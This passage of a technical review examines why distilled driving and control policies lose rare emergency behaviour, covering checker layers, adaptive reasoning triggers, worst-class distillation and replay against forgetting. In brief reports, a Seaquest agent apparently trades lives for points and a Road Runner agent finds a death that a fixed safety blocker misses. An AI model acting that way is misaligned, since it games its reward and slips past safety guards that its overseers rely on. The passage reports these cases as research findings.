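Waymo also checks the plans of students distilled from large teacher models, but on public roads, where no exact model of other road users exists. In a December 2025 post, Waymo described a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies the paths these students propose. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, which Waymo published in August 2026, adds that the layer is itself based on AI. The layer compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

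Waymo's December post reports more than 100 million autonomous miles and less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have. That record reflects the sensors, maps, students and validation layer together. Neither post reports how often the layer rejects a path, how many dangerous paths it misses or what the car does after a rejection. The December post states that distillation retains the teachers' "superior performance", but gives no scores for teachers and students in rare situations. Running the same simulated emergencies with the layer on and off would measure its contribution.

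In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Waymo's onboard software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai, justified the layer by saying that pure end-to-end systems, in which a network turns sensor data directly into driving commands, had not met the company's safety standard at the scale on which it operates. The article includes no measurements to support this. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour Waymo, which has done years of testing.

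How much the layer can catch depends partly on which components it shares with the driving system. The August post calls the layer independent, but the December post describes a single component, the World Decoder, that generates both the car's paths and the signals for validating them. It says the onboard system mirrors this design. If path generation and validation rely on the same perception, both may miss the same pedestrian.

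A checker can help much less when its errors overlap with the student's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the student proposes a dangerous path in one of every 1,000 emergencies and the checker misses one dangerous path in 100. If their errors are independent, a dangerous path gets through in one emergency in 100,000. Now suppose that half of the student's errors come from objects that neither component can detect. The checker misses all of those errors, so a dangerous path gets through in about one emergency in 2,000, roughly 50 times as often.

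A checker can also miss a danger even with complete sensor data. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. Driving past it would break no physical limit and perhaps no traffic law. In Waymo's design, a vision-language model, which interprets images using general knowledge learned from text and pictures, can suggest turning around or taking another route. Waymo considers such models too slow for real-time control, so the model supplies hints while faster components drive.

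### Reasoning only when needed

In NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Edge, the driving model itself controls when to use extra reasoning. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes the model, which has a two-billion-parameter backbone and turns camera images and navigation instructions into a driving path. It can also write out a chain of causes and effects before it produces the path, but does so "only when needed", because generating text takes time and computing power.

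*英伟达博客发声*, a November 2026 article from the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), reports that in routine driving the model outputs a special marker instead of a written explanation, but still processes the images and computes a path. NVIDIA has not disclosed a separate risk detector, so the model has to learn from training when to use the marker.

That training is a form of distillation. A larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, wrote explanations for moments in recorded drives, and Alpamayo 2 Edge learned from 3.7 million of these explanations. NVIDIA chose moments when the car's behaviour changed, such as when it began to slow or turn. This avoids filling the data with explanations of uneventful driving. But if the recorded car failed to react to a hazard, the method might produce no example of reasoning about it.

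NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning in simulation improved the model's closed-loop driving by 48.9%. 雷峰网 reports that across 875 simulated scenes, with three runs each, the model drove an average of 15.15 kilometres for every at-fault collision or departure from the road. Both figures measure overall driving, so they do not show how often the model skipped its reasoning in a scene that needed it, which is the error that matters most for this design.

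In Waymo's arrangement, a separate layer checks the path even if the student detected nothing unusual. Alpamayo 2 Edge uses the same compact model to detect that a scene is unusual and then to do the extra reasoning. A developer could add an outside checker, but without one, a hazard the model does not recognise may get neither a good fast response nor the extra reasoning.

### Whether there is time

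Slow reasoning helps only if it finishes while there is still time to act. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when an obstacle appears 40 metres ahead. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop. That leaves 15 metres, or 0.75 seconds, to decide.

According to a summary on NVIDIA's page, Alpamayo 2 Edge takes 160–190 milliseconds to turn camera images into a path. The car would travel less than four metres in that time and could still stop. The language model that supervised the warehouse robot took about 1.5 seconds per answer. In that time the car would travel 30 metres, leaving only ten in which to stop. Waiting for an answer is safe for the warehouse robot, but not for a car at speed or an aircraft on a collision course.

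*CAR-VLA* (2026) reflects the same conclusion. It sorts driving scenes by complexity and risk, using detailed reasoning for complex, low-risk scenes and a brief "Reflex Response" focused on the threat for all high-risk scenes. Slow reasoning is more useful for hazards the car can detect well in advance. If the burning vehicle is 200 metres away, the same car has ten seconds before reaching it. The car could also slow down while it reasons, if that is safe.

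### Learning when to call for help

Designers also have to choose what triggers the slow response. *SAGE-Drive* (2026) surveys methods that use scene complexity, model confidence, risk level or the predicted error of the fast path. *STEER* (2026) trains the model to choose between a direct answer and a reasoned one before it generates a path, without using complexity labels.

A student's confidence is a poor signal for when to call the planner if the student has lost the rare behaviour. If a student gives braking a probability of 1 in 10,000 in every state, including emergencies, its confidence in driving on is always 99.99%, so a rule that calls the planner when confidence drops below 90% would never call it.

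Learning the trigger brings back the original problem, because the student rarely needs help and never asking for it is almost always the right choice. Reinforcement learning can also favour never asking. *AdaThinkDrive* (2025) rewards its model for reasoning when this suits the scene. According to *SAGE-Drive*, the reward compares the quality of the paths produced with and without reasoning.

If a similar scheme deducted 0.01 points each time the model reasoned, and reasoning gained one point in one scene out of 10,000, reasoning in every scene would lose 0.0099 points per scene on average. Until the model could tell the rare scenes from the rest, training would push it to stop reasoning. It would then get no more examples of reasoning improving the score. A model that had learned when to reason could also forget this during later training on routine driving, just as it could forget how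 to brake.

Asking for help may still be easier to learn than the emergency response itself, because a needless request usually does little harm. Let p be the probability that the fast action is disastrously wrong, B the harm that a slow response would prevent and c the cost of asking for one. Asking is worthwhile when

$$p\,B > c$$

If a missed emergency stop does 10,000 units of harm (B) and a needless request does 1 (c), the student should ask whenever p exceeds 1 in 10,000. In a million ordinary states, it could ask needlessly 10,000 times, or 1% of the time, and do no more harm than one missed emergency stop. With a threshold this low, the student does not have to identify emergencies precisely, but it still has to give an emergency a higher p than an empty road. A network can learn to do that only if its training data contain enough emergencies like the ones it will meet.

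## Why students lose rare behaviour: data, averaging, capacity or missing information

Adding emergencies to the training data helps only if the student fails because it saw too few of them. A student can also miss an emergency stop because the planner itself chooses badly in emergencies, the training loss averages two good manoeuvres into a bad one, the student is too small, or its sensors don't show the hazard. The remedies offered by each of the four views address only some of these causes.

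Compounding error occurs only in states the student reaches through its own actions, and forgetting happens only after it has learned to brake. The causes below can apply even when the student has never learned to brake in the states the planner visits.

### Scarce examples and confident mistakes

The clearest measurements of what distillation does to rare cases come from image classification, where every test image has a known right answer. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, used a set of small photographs in 100 classes, thinned out until the commonest class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. They trained a teacher network on the true labels, then trained a student of the same design with the loss

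$$\ell = -(1-\alpha)\log P(y) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{y'} p_{y'} \log P(y')$$

where y is the true class, P is the student's probability for a class, p is the teacher's, and α sets how much the student relies on the teacher. Compared with the same network trained on true labels alone, distillation raised overall accuracy by about 1 percentage point and lowered accuracy on the ten rarest classes by about 2. In another set of runs, overall accuracy rose by 2.2 points, while accuracy on the ten worst classes fell from 2.3% to 0.9%. The network was close to useless on those classes even before distillation.

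The student was as large as its teacher and saw the same images, so neither a lack of capacity nor missing information explains the loss. Lukasik and colleagues looked at the teacher's mistakes instead. They sorted the classes into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy and measured its average margin on test images in each group. The margin is the probability the teacher gives the right class minus the highest probability it gives a wrong one. If it gives an image of an otter a 20% chance of being an otter and a 70% chance of being a seal, the margin is −50 points. The average margin was negative in five of the ten groups, and in those groups the student was generally even less accurate than the teacher.

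That is only a correlation, but their remedy supports the explanation. They gave each class its own α, high where the teacher was confidently right on held-out images and zero where it was wrong on average. Accuracy on the ten worst classes rose from 0.9% to 4.2%. This was better than without distillation, and overall accuracy rose too. On a balanced version of the dataset, shuffling these α values among the classes removed the benefit, so it mattered which classes the student learned from the teacher. On a larger long-tailed dataset, however, the remedy made almost no difference to the worst classes.

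Rarity alone did not predict the harm. In a ten-class dataset with the same imbalance, distillation raised accuracy on the worst class by 4.4 points, probably because the classes were easy enough to learn from a few images.

Lukasik and colleagues could use the true labels where the teacher was unreliable, but an engineer who distils a planner usually has only the planner's own actions as labels. The engineer can still check those actions by giving the planner much more time to search, or by simulating what happens next, as Zhong and colleagues did for PDM-Lite. If a longer search often changes the planner's choice in emergencies, its ordinary labels for emergencies are suspect, and collecting more of them will teach the student more mistakes.

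### Training for the worst class

Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance*, replaced the usual average loss with the loss on whichever class the student handles worst:

$$L_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \max_{y} L_y(\pi)$$

Here L_y is the average loss on class y, which in driving might be a type of emergency. Under this objective, good results on common classes cannot make up for failure on a rare one.

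Small batches of data give an unreliable estimate of the maximum, so the algorithm keeps a weight for every class. After each round, it multiplies the weight of class y by exp(γL_y), where γ is a step size, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. A class that the student keeps getting wrong therefore gains influence. The algorithm measures L_y on separate validation images, because a large network can fit all its training images and still fail on new ones.

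The same fact limits the weighting methods described earlier. If a student already fits every recorded emergency, its loss on them is close to zero, and multiplying that loss by 526 changes almost nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore put the weights inside the loss, where they act as a margin. The student has to score a heavily weighted class further above the other classes before the loss becomes small.

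The table shows results on the long-tailed set of 100 classes, with a teacher and student of equal size. The average counts every class equally.

| Teacher trained for | Student trained for | Accuracy on worst class | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | Ordinary average | 0.0% | 43.9% |
| Ordinary average | Equal weight for each class | 4.4% | 50.4% |
| Worst class | Worst class | 13.2% | 31.9% |

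Equal weights improved both measures. Concentrating on the worst class helped the student classify more of it correctly, but average accuracy was 12 points lower than with ordinary distillation, and the student still misclassified 87% of that class.

A teacher with higher accuracy on its worst class can produce a student with lower worst-class accuracy. On a balanced ten-class dataset, a teacher trained for its worst class reached 90.1% accuracy on that class, compared with 86.5% for an ordinary teacher. But students trained for the worst class reached 85.1% when they learned from that teacher and 90.9% when they learned from the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues explain that the student needs a teacher with accurate probabilities within each class, and training for the worst class can distort them.

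*Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (Vilouras, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar trade-off when a large network is distilled into a smaller one. The task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the rare groups were birds on the wrong background, such as a waterbird on land. Ordinary distillation gave 95.2% average accuracy and 78.0% on the worst group. Giving extra weight to groups with high losses raised worst-group accuracy to 81.7% but lowered average accuracy to 86.6%.

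These results all come from image classification rather than planning, so a mistake does not change the next input, and each image has a single right answer. The size of the trade-off could be quite different for a driving policy, where one missed stop ends the run and several actions may be equally good.

### Steering between two good paths

Having several good actions creates a problem of its own. Suppose a crate lies in the middle of a wide lane, and a car has to shift at least 1.5 metres to clear it. The planner breaks ties at random, so it shifts 2 metres to the left half the time and 2 metres to the right the other half. A student trained with squared error predicts a single shift x, counted as positive to the left. Its expected loss is

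$$\tfrac12 (x-2)^2 + \tfrac12 (x+2)^2 = x^2 + 4$$

The loss is smallest when x is 0, which takes the car straight into the crate. Always passing on the left would be safe, but its loss is 8, twice as high. If the planner went left 80% of the time, the prediction with the lowest loss would be a shift of 1.2 metres to the left, and the car would still hit the crate.

More recordings would only help the student estimate the average more precisely, and a larger network would only fit that average better. Giving the scene more weight multiplies the whole expression without moving its minimum. Labels on the student's own states may help a little, because once the car has drifted left, the planner will probably keep choosing left. But a student that drives straight at the crate keeps getting labels that cancel out.

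The student needs an output that can represent both manoeuvres, which is why Dalal and colleagues gave their robot arm a mixture of distributions. *RAPiD* (Reddy, Barua and colleagues, 2026) distilled a diffusion planner, which turns random noise into a path by removing the noise in many small steps. Different starting noise can lead to different manoeuvres. The student learns to skip most of the steps and needs only two in use. During training, it receives a noisy path and a version that the teacher has cleaned slightly, and it has to predict the same final path from both. In use, it draws 32 candidate paths at once, and a separate network, the critic, picks the one with the best predicted score for safety, comfort and progress.

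This cut the time per decision from 100.9 to 18.4 milliseconds. The table compares the teacher with versions of the student on 1,118 simulated scenes in which other cars react.

| Version | Driving score | No-collision score | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 82.8 | 0.947 | 0.937 |
| Student, one path | 79.2 | 0.943 | 0.872 |
| Student, random choice from 32 | 79.2 | 0.939 | 0.879 |
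| Student, critic's choice from 32 | 82.1 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Same, with one step instead of two | 78.0 | 0.890 | 0.850 |

Without the critic, the student was slightly worse than its teacher at avoiding collisions. Sampling more paths did not help until the critic chose among them, so the improvement came from the critic rather than from copying the teacher. The final gain of 0.008 in the no-collision score equals about nine scenes. The student also made less progress, because the critic's training gave more weight to comfort and following distance than the benchmark does. Some of the added safety is therefore probably just more cautious driving.

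Reddy and colleagues attribute the one-step student's failure to averaging. They found a more extreme case in four simulated mazes with several possible routes. The student scored 0 in all four when it used one step and between 49 and 81 when it used two.

A student that learns all of its teacher's manoeuvres still won't learn any that the teacher lacks. In a test of 80 unusual scenes, the teacher scored 29 and the student 30. Both scored 0 in scenes that required getting around crashed vehicles. In scenes with jaywalking pedestrians, the teacher scored 26 and the student 27, while a simple car-following rule scored 66.

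### Whether the student is too small

Engineers can test whether capacity is the problem by changing only the student's size. Results from such tests are mixed. Islam and colleagues' smaller driving students collided far more often than their larger ones. But *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the car maker Xiaomi, describes a camera-based student that did not get safer as its image network grew across three sizes, all with the same driving data.

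| Image network | Overall score | No-collision score | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 94.4 | 99.2 | 91.8 |
| Medium | 94.5 | 98.9 | 92.4 |
| Large | 94.8 | 99.0 | 93.1 |

The overall score rose because the larger students made more progress. A developer who looked only at that score might conclude that too little capacity had been limiting safety as well.

*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that a low-capacity student can learn only the part of the teacher's knowledge that it can represent. When such a student is trained on an average loss, giving up rare behaviour raises the loss least. Removing ordinary states from the data changes this. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), the researchers trained small students only on states where the grid was heavily loaded, so that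 quiet periods would not use up the students' capacity. The students outperformed their teacher, but the researchers note that the teacher was only partly trained and that the students' design suited the task, so it is unclear how much the filtering helped.

Having the teacher label the student's own outputs does not remove the limit. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) applied on-policy distillation to language models and found that smaller students stayed further below their teacher, and that the gains came from problems the students could already solve in some attempts.

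A quicker check is whether the student can fit the recorded emergencies at all. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared safe and unsafe students only in runs where both had reached almost zero training error, so a failure on new tasks could not be explained by a student being too small for its data. For the braking student, engineers could give emergencies a large weight and train until the loss stops falling. If the student then brakes in the recorded emergencies but not in new ones, it has the capacity and needs more varied examples. If it still fails in the recorded ones, it may be too small. The engineers also need to check ordinary states, because even a tiny network can pass the emergency test by always braking.

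*Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes comparing student sizes by choosing the fragile cases with the smallest of three students and then testing the larger ones on the same cases. Some of the smallest student's failures will have been due to chance, so it should be retested on those cases too. Otherwise the comparison will overstate the larger students' advantage.

### What the student cannot see

Many driving teachers are "privileged", meaning they receive the simulator's exact record of the scene while the student gets only camera images. Such a teacher is easier to build because it does not have to recognise anything. The teacher in *DriveZero* receives the positions of up to 95 other road users over the last 0.8 seconds, along with the map and the traffic lights. The student receives data on its own motion, a navigation command and one current image from each of four cameras. A single image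 does not directly show how fast the car ahead is slowing down, though its brake lights may give a clue.

Let s be the full state and o what the student observes. With unlimited data and capacity, a student trained with the log loss learns

$$P(a \mid o) = \sum_s P(s \mid o)\, \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

where π*(a|s) is the probability that the teacher chooses action a in state s. The student mixes together the teacher's actions in all the states that look the same to it.

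Suppose that a child is about to step out from behind one in every 1,000 parked vans. The teacher can see the child, so it brakes for that van and drives past the other 999 at full speed. The student sees only vans, and learns to brake with a probability of 0.1%. If hitting the child does 10,000 units of harm, driving on does an average of 10 units per van. As with the plastic bags, a large enough weight on the emergency would make the student stop at every van, which might do 20 units of harm per van through delays and rear-end collisions. Slowing down at every van might prevent the accident and do only 1 unit of harm per van. The teacher never demonstrates this precaution, because it can always see whether a child is there. More examples from this teacher would therefore neither show the student which vans hide a child nor teach it to slow down at all of them.

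The table compares the teacher and student in *DriveZero*. One version of the student trained on an extra 237,000 simulated scenes. Higher scores are better, and the time-to-collision score measures safety margins.

| Measure | Teacher (exact state) | Student (cameras) | Student, extra scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, ordinary scenes | 95.8 | 94.8 | 95.3 |
| No-collision, ordinary scenes | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
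| Time-to-collision, ordinary scenes | 99.1 | 96.0 | 97.3 |
| No-collision, scenes with the car moved off its recorded path | 94.4 | 90.5 | 94.6 |

The overall scores differ by one point, but the student's shortfall from a perfect no-collision score is five times the teacher's. Averaging is unlikely to be the cause, because the student proposes 64 paths and training corrects only the one closest to the teacher's, so different outputs can specialise in different manoeuvres. A lack of capacity is also unlikely, given the results for the three sizes. The extra data closed the gap completely in the displaced scenes, so the student had lacked examples there, but most of the gap remained in ordinary scenes. Missing information could explain the rest, but the researchers did not test this by giving the student the exact state.

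*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly in the CARLA simulator. It kept the student and the amount of data the same but changed the teacher, PDM-Lite, to rely less on things the student could not know. The new teacher ignored pedestrians and traffic lights outside the student's camera view. It also drove more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and braked near visible hazards without relying on exact measurements of their speed. The student's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on long routes and from 83.6 to 84.9 on short ones, while the teacher's own score stayed the same. The new teacher was also more cautious, so hidden information may not explain the whole improvement.

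The opposite experiment gives the student more information. *Mind the Privileged-to-Camera Gap* (2026) describes a version of a camera-based model that receives the exact positions of other road users instead of estimating them from images. If a student still misses emergencies with this help, locating other road users is not its main problem. If it stops missing them, either the images lack the cue or the student has not learned to find it, and a larger network or more images can help only in the second case. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports negligible gains from making the student wider and deeper, and interprets this as a sign that the student's input lacked the necessary information.

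Missing information can also look like averaging. Suppose the planner passes the crate on the left whenever a cyclist is hidden behind it on the right. From the student's inputs, the planner's choice of side looks random. A student that reproduces both manoeuvres will avoid the crate but sometimes hit the cyclist. Engineers can tell the difference by running the planner several times from the same full state. If its choice varies, both sides are probably acceptable. If it always picks the same side, something in the state determines the choice, and that information may be missing from the student's inputs.

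Several causes can operate at once. It makes sense to check the planner's labels first, because the other tests all treat them as correct.

| Cause | Diagnostic test | Remedy that could work |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels from the planner | A longer search or a simulation of the labelled action reveals a better choice | Improve the planner, or replace its labels in those states |
| Too few different examples | The student handles recorded emergencies but fails in new ones | Record or simulate more varied emergencies |
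| Too little weight in the loss | The student fails in recorded emergencies until their weight increases | Weight or sample them more heavily, along with look-alike ordinary states |
| Averaging | The planner varies its manoeuvre from an identical state, and the student's action falls in between | Use an output that keeps manoeuvres separate, and a way to choose among them |
| Too little capacity | The student cannot fit emergencies and ordinary states together, but a larger one can with the same data | Use a larger student or several specialised ones, or guard the rare cases separately |
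| Missing information | The student succeeds when it receives the exact state, while a larger network and more images do not help | Add sensors or earlier images, or make the planner act on what the student can observe |

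## Whether replaying dangerous states prevents forgetting

A student that has learned to brake can still lose the skill in later training. As it gets better at avoiding danger, it meets fewer dangerous states, so fewer appear in its new training data and forgetting becomes more likely. The obvious remedy is replay, storing the dangerous states and continuing to train on them. The results are mixed, and nearly all of them come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error with no planner to copy.

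### How avoiding a danger leads to forgetting it

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) describes a cycle in DQN, the Atari player that trains on random samples of its recent experience. Early in training, the agent causes many catastrophes, and training on them teaches it to avoid more. As it improves, uneventful experience replaces the catastrophes in its memory. Later updates can then raise the network's scores for dangerous actions, with no data to correct them, until the agent tries one again.

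A larger penalty for catastrophes does not stop the cycle of forgetting, because the penalty has no effect once the experience containing it has been discarded. Keeping all past experience and sampling it uniformly only delays forgetting, since dangerous states become an ever smaller share of the total.

Lipton and colleagues built a game simple enough to solve by hand to show the cycle in its simplest form. A player stands on a hill that rises to the right, at a position s between 0 and 1, and moves left or right by about 0.01 per turn. Each turn gives a reward of s, so the reward is larger higher up the hill, but stepping past either edge is fatal. A good policy moves right below some threshold and left above it. DQN quickly found such a policy, but with further training it began moving right from every position and fell off.

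### Intrinsic fear

Their remedy, intrinsic fear, gives the agent a second network that keeps training on danger. It works as follows:

1. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the program puts the last k states before it into a danger buffer. The number k is the "fear radius". Other states go into a safe buffer.
2. The second network, the fear model, learns to tell the two kinds of state apart. Half of each training batch comes from the danger buffer and half from the safe one. Its output F(s) is a score between 0 and 1 for how likely state s is to lead to a catastrophe within k steps.
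3. DQN trains towards a target that includes a penalty for entering a state the fear model scores as dangerous:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

The first two terms are DQN's usual target, and λ, the "fear factor", sets the size of the penalty. The program raises λ gradually from zero. The danger buffer never discards a state, which is feasible because catastrophes are rare.

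Since half of every batch is dangerous, F overstates the true risk. A state as dangerous as the average state gets a score of 0.5. Lipton and colleagues therefore prove a limit on how much reward the agent can lose through this caution. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in a danger state with probability ε, that policy incurs at most λε in penalties per step. The policy that scores highest with penalties included therefore earns at most λε less per step than the best policy. If λ is 0.5 and ε is 1%, the loss is at most 0.005. With the same ε and a λ of 40, the value they used in the hill game, the loss could be as high as 0.4. The guarantee is weak for jobs in which even the best policy often passes close to danger, such as merging into fast traffic.

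In the hill game, every agent with a fear model stopped falling off within 14 runs. Results varied more on three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agent with a fear model scored more and lost fewer lives. In Freeway, it learned quickly, while plain DQN never scored in a few thousand episodes. The gain there was in learning speed, since plain DQN had learned nothing it could forget. In Seaquest, the agent with a fear model scored more but lost lives about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it had found a way to trade lives for points, which a modest penalty does not prevent.

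Results depended heavily on the fear radius. In Cart-Pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, a short radius gave erratic results, with some runs surviving for millions of steps and others having many catastrophes. In the bad runs, the fear model detected danger only in the last five moves, when the pole was already certain to fall. A radius of 20 worked much better. Similarly, a car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 2.5 seconds to stop, or 25 decisions at ten a second, so a buffer of the last five states before each crash would hold only states in which the crash was already unavoidable.

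Lipton and colleagues also tried ordinary replay, training DQN more often on the catastrophic states themselves. It did no better than plain DQN, and they concluded that the states leading up to a catastrophe seem to be necessary. They give no figures for this comparison, but it gives reason to doubt the simplest form of replay. Intrinsic fear's success doesn't contradict this result, because the danger buffer trains the fear model and affects the agent only through the penalty.

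### A Pong agent that kept attempting catastrophes

An agent might return to a catastrophe because it has forgotten the danger or because it picks some actions at random. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, separated the two explanations in Pong. They defined a catastrophe as the paddle going near the bottom of the screen. For about four hours, a person watched the agent play, blocked every move that would have taken the paddle there, and penalised the agent for trying. A classifier called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person and took over. The agent mastered the game without causing a catastrophe.

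It never stopped attempting them, however. The table gives attempted catastrophes per episode after long training.

| How the agent chose actions | Still learning | Learning rate set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The agent did worse when it stopped choosing actions at random but kept learning, so chance cannot explain most of the attempts. Turning off learning alone cut the attempts by three quarters, and they ended only when the agent also stopped choosing at random. After the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3 as training continued.

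Saunders and colleagues also trained an agent that received the penalties but had no Blocker. The penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a game, yet the agent kept causing catastrophes at a low rate. This supports the claim that a larger penalty does not prevent forgetting.

The simplest protection for a distilled student is therefore to stop training it once it has passed its tests. That is often impractical, because engineers need to update a driving policy for new cities and vehicles. They could instead freeze a guard, so that it can't forget, and let the student go on learning. The Pong Blocker, which never changed, even stopped an agent that had previously trained to seek out the forbidden zone. But a student that keeps learning can find dangers the guard doesn't detect. In Road Runner, where the ways to die were more varied, an agent eventually found one that an early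 Blocker did not detect, by waiting in the top right corner of the screen. The death rate climbed almost to the level with no Blocker. Correcting errors in the Blocker's training labels and retraining it cut deaths to a twentieth of that rate.

### Restarting failed episodes

Ferguson and Law (2018), in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, tried to prevent forgetting by replaying whole episodes. Their agent steered a simulated model car to a target while avoiding a randomly moving obstacle. It still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of training steps, and they suspected forgetting was the cause. Whenever an episode ended in a negative reward, they saved its starting state. The next episode then had a fixed probability of beginning from one of these saved states. The agent navigated more cautiously, but its average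 reward did not improve.

A gain in safety could easily leave average reward unchanged. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the target and lost 1 for crashing. Leaving aside some small penalties, suppose it reaches the target in 85% of episodes and crashes in 15%. Its average reward is 0.70, about the best that Ferguson and Law achieved. Now suppose that extra caution cuts crashes to 10%, but the agent runs out of time in another 10% of episodes and reaches the target in 80%. The average is still 0.70, although crashes have fallen by a third. If the agent lost 100 points for a crash instead of 1, the average would rise from −14.15 to −9.20.

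Ferguson and Law do not report crashes separately, so we can't tell whether their method made the policy usefully safer. They also restarted from the beginning of the episode, which may come long before the crash, and the obstacle moves differently each time, so the second attempt may involve no danger. They call their version naive. Restarting a few seconds before each crash and counting the crashes would have been a much stronger test.

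### Which memories to keep

A machine that learns for years cannot store all its experience, so Isele and Cosgun (2018), in *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, compared rules for deciding what to keep. Their simulated car learned to handle five kinds of road junction one after another by choosing when to wait and when to go. When it stored only its latest 1,000 experiences, it forgot how to handle earlier junctions as it learned later ones. Isele and Cosgun then added a long-term store alongside this short-term memory and tested four ways of filling it.

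| Rule | What the store keeps | Did the car forget? |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Experiences with the largest temporal-difference errors | Yes |
| Reward | Experiences followed by the largest total reward or penalty | Yes |
| Distribution matching | A random sample of all experience so far | No |
| Coverage | Experiences with few similar ones already in the store | No |

Isele and Cosgun think selecting by surprise failed because large errors mark what the network has not yet learned, so a store full of them contains little that the network knows and could forget. They suggest that the reward rule failed because it kept the rewarding moments without the decisions that led to them. A store of crashes alone would also leave out the decisions that came before, as does a fear radius that is too short.

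Distribution matching did slightly better than coverage when every junction got equal training time, but it is a poor rule for keeping rare dangers. It gives each experience a random number and keeps those with the highest numbers. If it chose 1,000 states from the million driving states that include 100 emergencies, the store would hold 0.1 emergencies on average, and about nine times out of ten it would hold none.

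In a test closer to this problem, the car trained on 2,000 experiences of turning right, followed by 25,000 of crossing a six-lane road. It learned the crossing about equally well with either rule, but it remembered the right turn better with coverage, because the store had kept more examples of it. Coverage depends on a good measure of similarity, though. It did worse than usual on images of handwritten digits, probably because it lacked such a measure, while surprise worked fairly well. An emergency can also differ from an ordinary scene only in the brake lights of the car ahead, and under a crude measure the two would count as duplicates.

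*Replay in Deep Learning* (Hayes, Krishnan and colleagues, 2021) describes large supervised learning studies in which replaying random examples worked almost as well as selecting them by more elaborate rules. It also describes smaller studies in which it helped to replay the examples on which new training would harm performance most. Such comparisons usually measure average accuracy, which would hardly change if the model forgot a few rare cases.

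### Priority by current error or a fixed share

In prioritised replay, how often a stored dangerous state is used depends on the student's latest recorded error on it. The alternative is to reserve a fixed share of every batch for dangerous states, whatever the error.

The two rules differ sharply once the student has learned to brake. Suppose its error is 0.01 in each of the 100 emergencies and averages 0.05 in ordinary states. If the program samples in proportion to error, emergencies make up one training example in 50,000, a fifth of their natural share. In batches of 4,096, any particular emergency comes up about once in 1,200 batches. The program updates a state's recorded error only when it replays that state, so the student could forget an emergency and train for hundreds of batches before the program sampled it more often. With a fixed share of 5%, emergencies appear in every batch,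 even while the student still gets them right.

Reserving a fixed share of replay for dangerous states requires someone to decide which states are dangerous. It also carries the same risks of memorisation and excessive caution as giving those states large weights.

Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, looked for forgetting within a single game. In Montezuma's Revenge, one of their main examples, the player explores a series of rooms. Their agent, a successor to DQN that uses prioritised replay, got stuck at a score of about 6,600. They copied its network and had the copy begin every game at the point where the original had got stuck. The copy reached scores of up to 14,500. Across the Atari games they tested, the same procedure gave a median improvement of 25%, while training the original agent for twice as long gave about 3%.

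The copy had an advantage because training it on later rooms could not overwrite what the original had learned about earlier ones. Within one network, training on any stretch of Montezuma's Revenge increased the prediction errors on the other stretches. This interference depends on the game, since training on one stretch of Pong mostly reduced the errors elsewhere.

Fedus and colleagues warn that prioritised replay can make such interference worse. In their records, the agent trained mainly on the first stretch of the game, then on later ones, and eventually alternated between them instead of mixing them evenly. But they did not compare forgetting in two agents that differed only in prioritisation. Plain DQN, which samples uniformly, also improved by a median of 17% with a separate copy, and they note that its data can shift too as it reaches new parts of a game. Their results are better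 evidence for giving rare states a separate network than for the claim that prioritised replay worsens interference.

### Copying past behaviour

Replay has worked best in combination with a form of distillation. Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, introduced a method called CLEAR, in which half of each batch is new experience and half is a random sample of old experience. For the old half, the network also trains to reproduce its own earlier behaviour, using the loss

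$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s) \log \frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

where μ is the probability that the agent gave to action a when it recorded the experience and π is the probability it gives now. If the agent once braked with a probability of 99% and now gives braking one chance in 10,000, the loss in that state is about 9.1. If the probabilities have not changed, the loss is zero. A second term does the same for the network's estimates of future reward.

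The researchers trained an agent on three tasks in a three-dimensional game world, cycling repeatedly through them one at a time. The table gives the average score over all of training, so periods of forgetting lower it.

| Training method | Exploring | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
| One network, no replay | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
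| CLEAR without copying | 28.7 | 7.8 | 16.6 |
| CLEAR | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| CLEAR, memory of about 1 experience in 200 | 30.3 | 8.0 | 18.1 |

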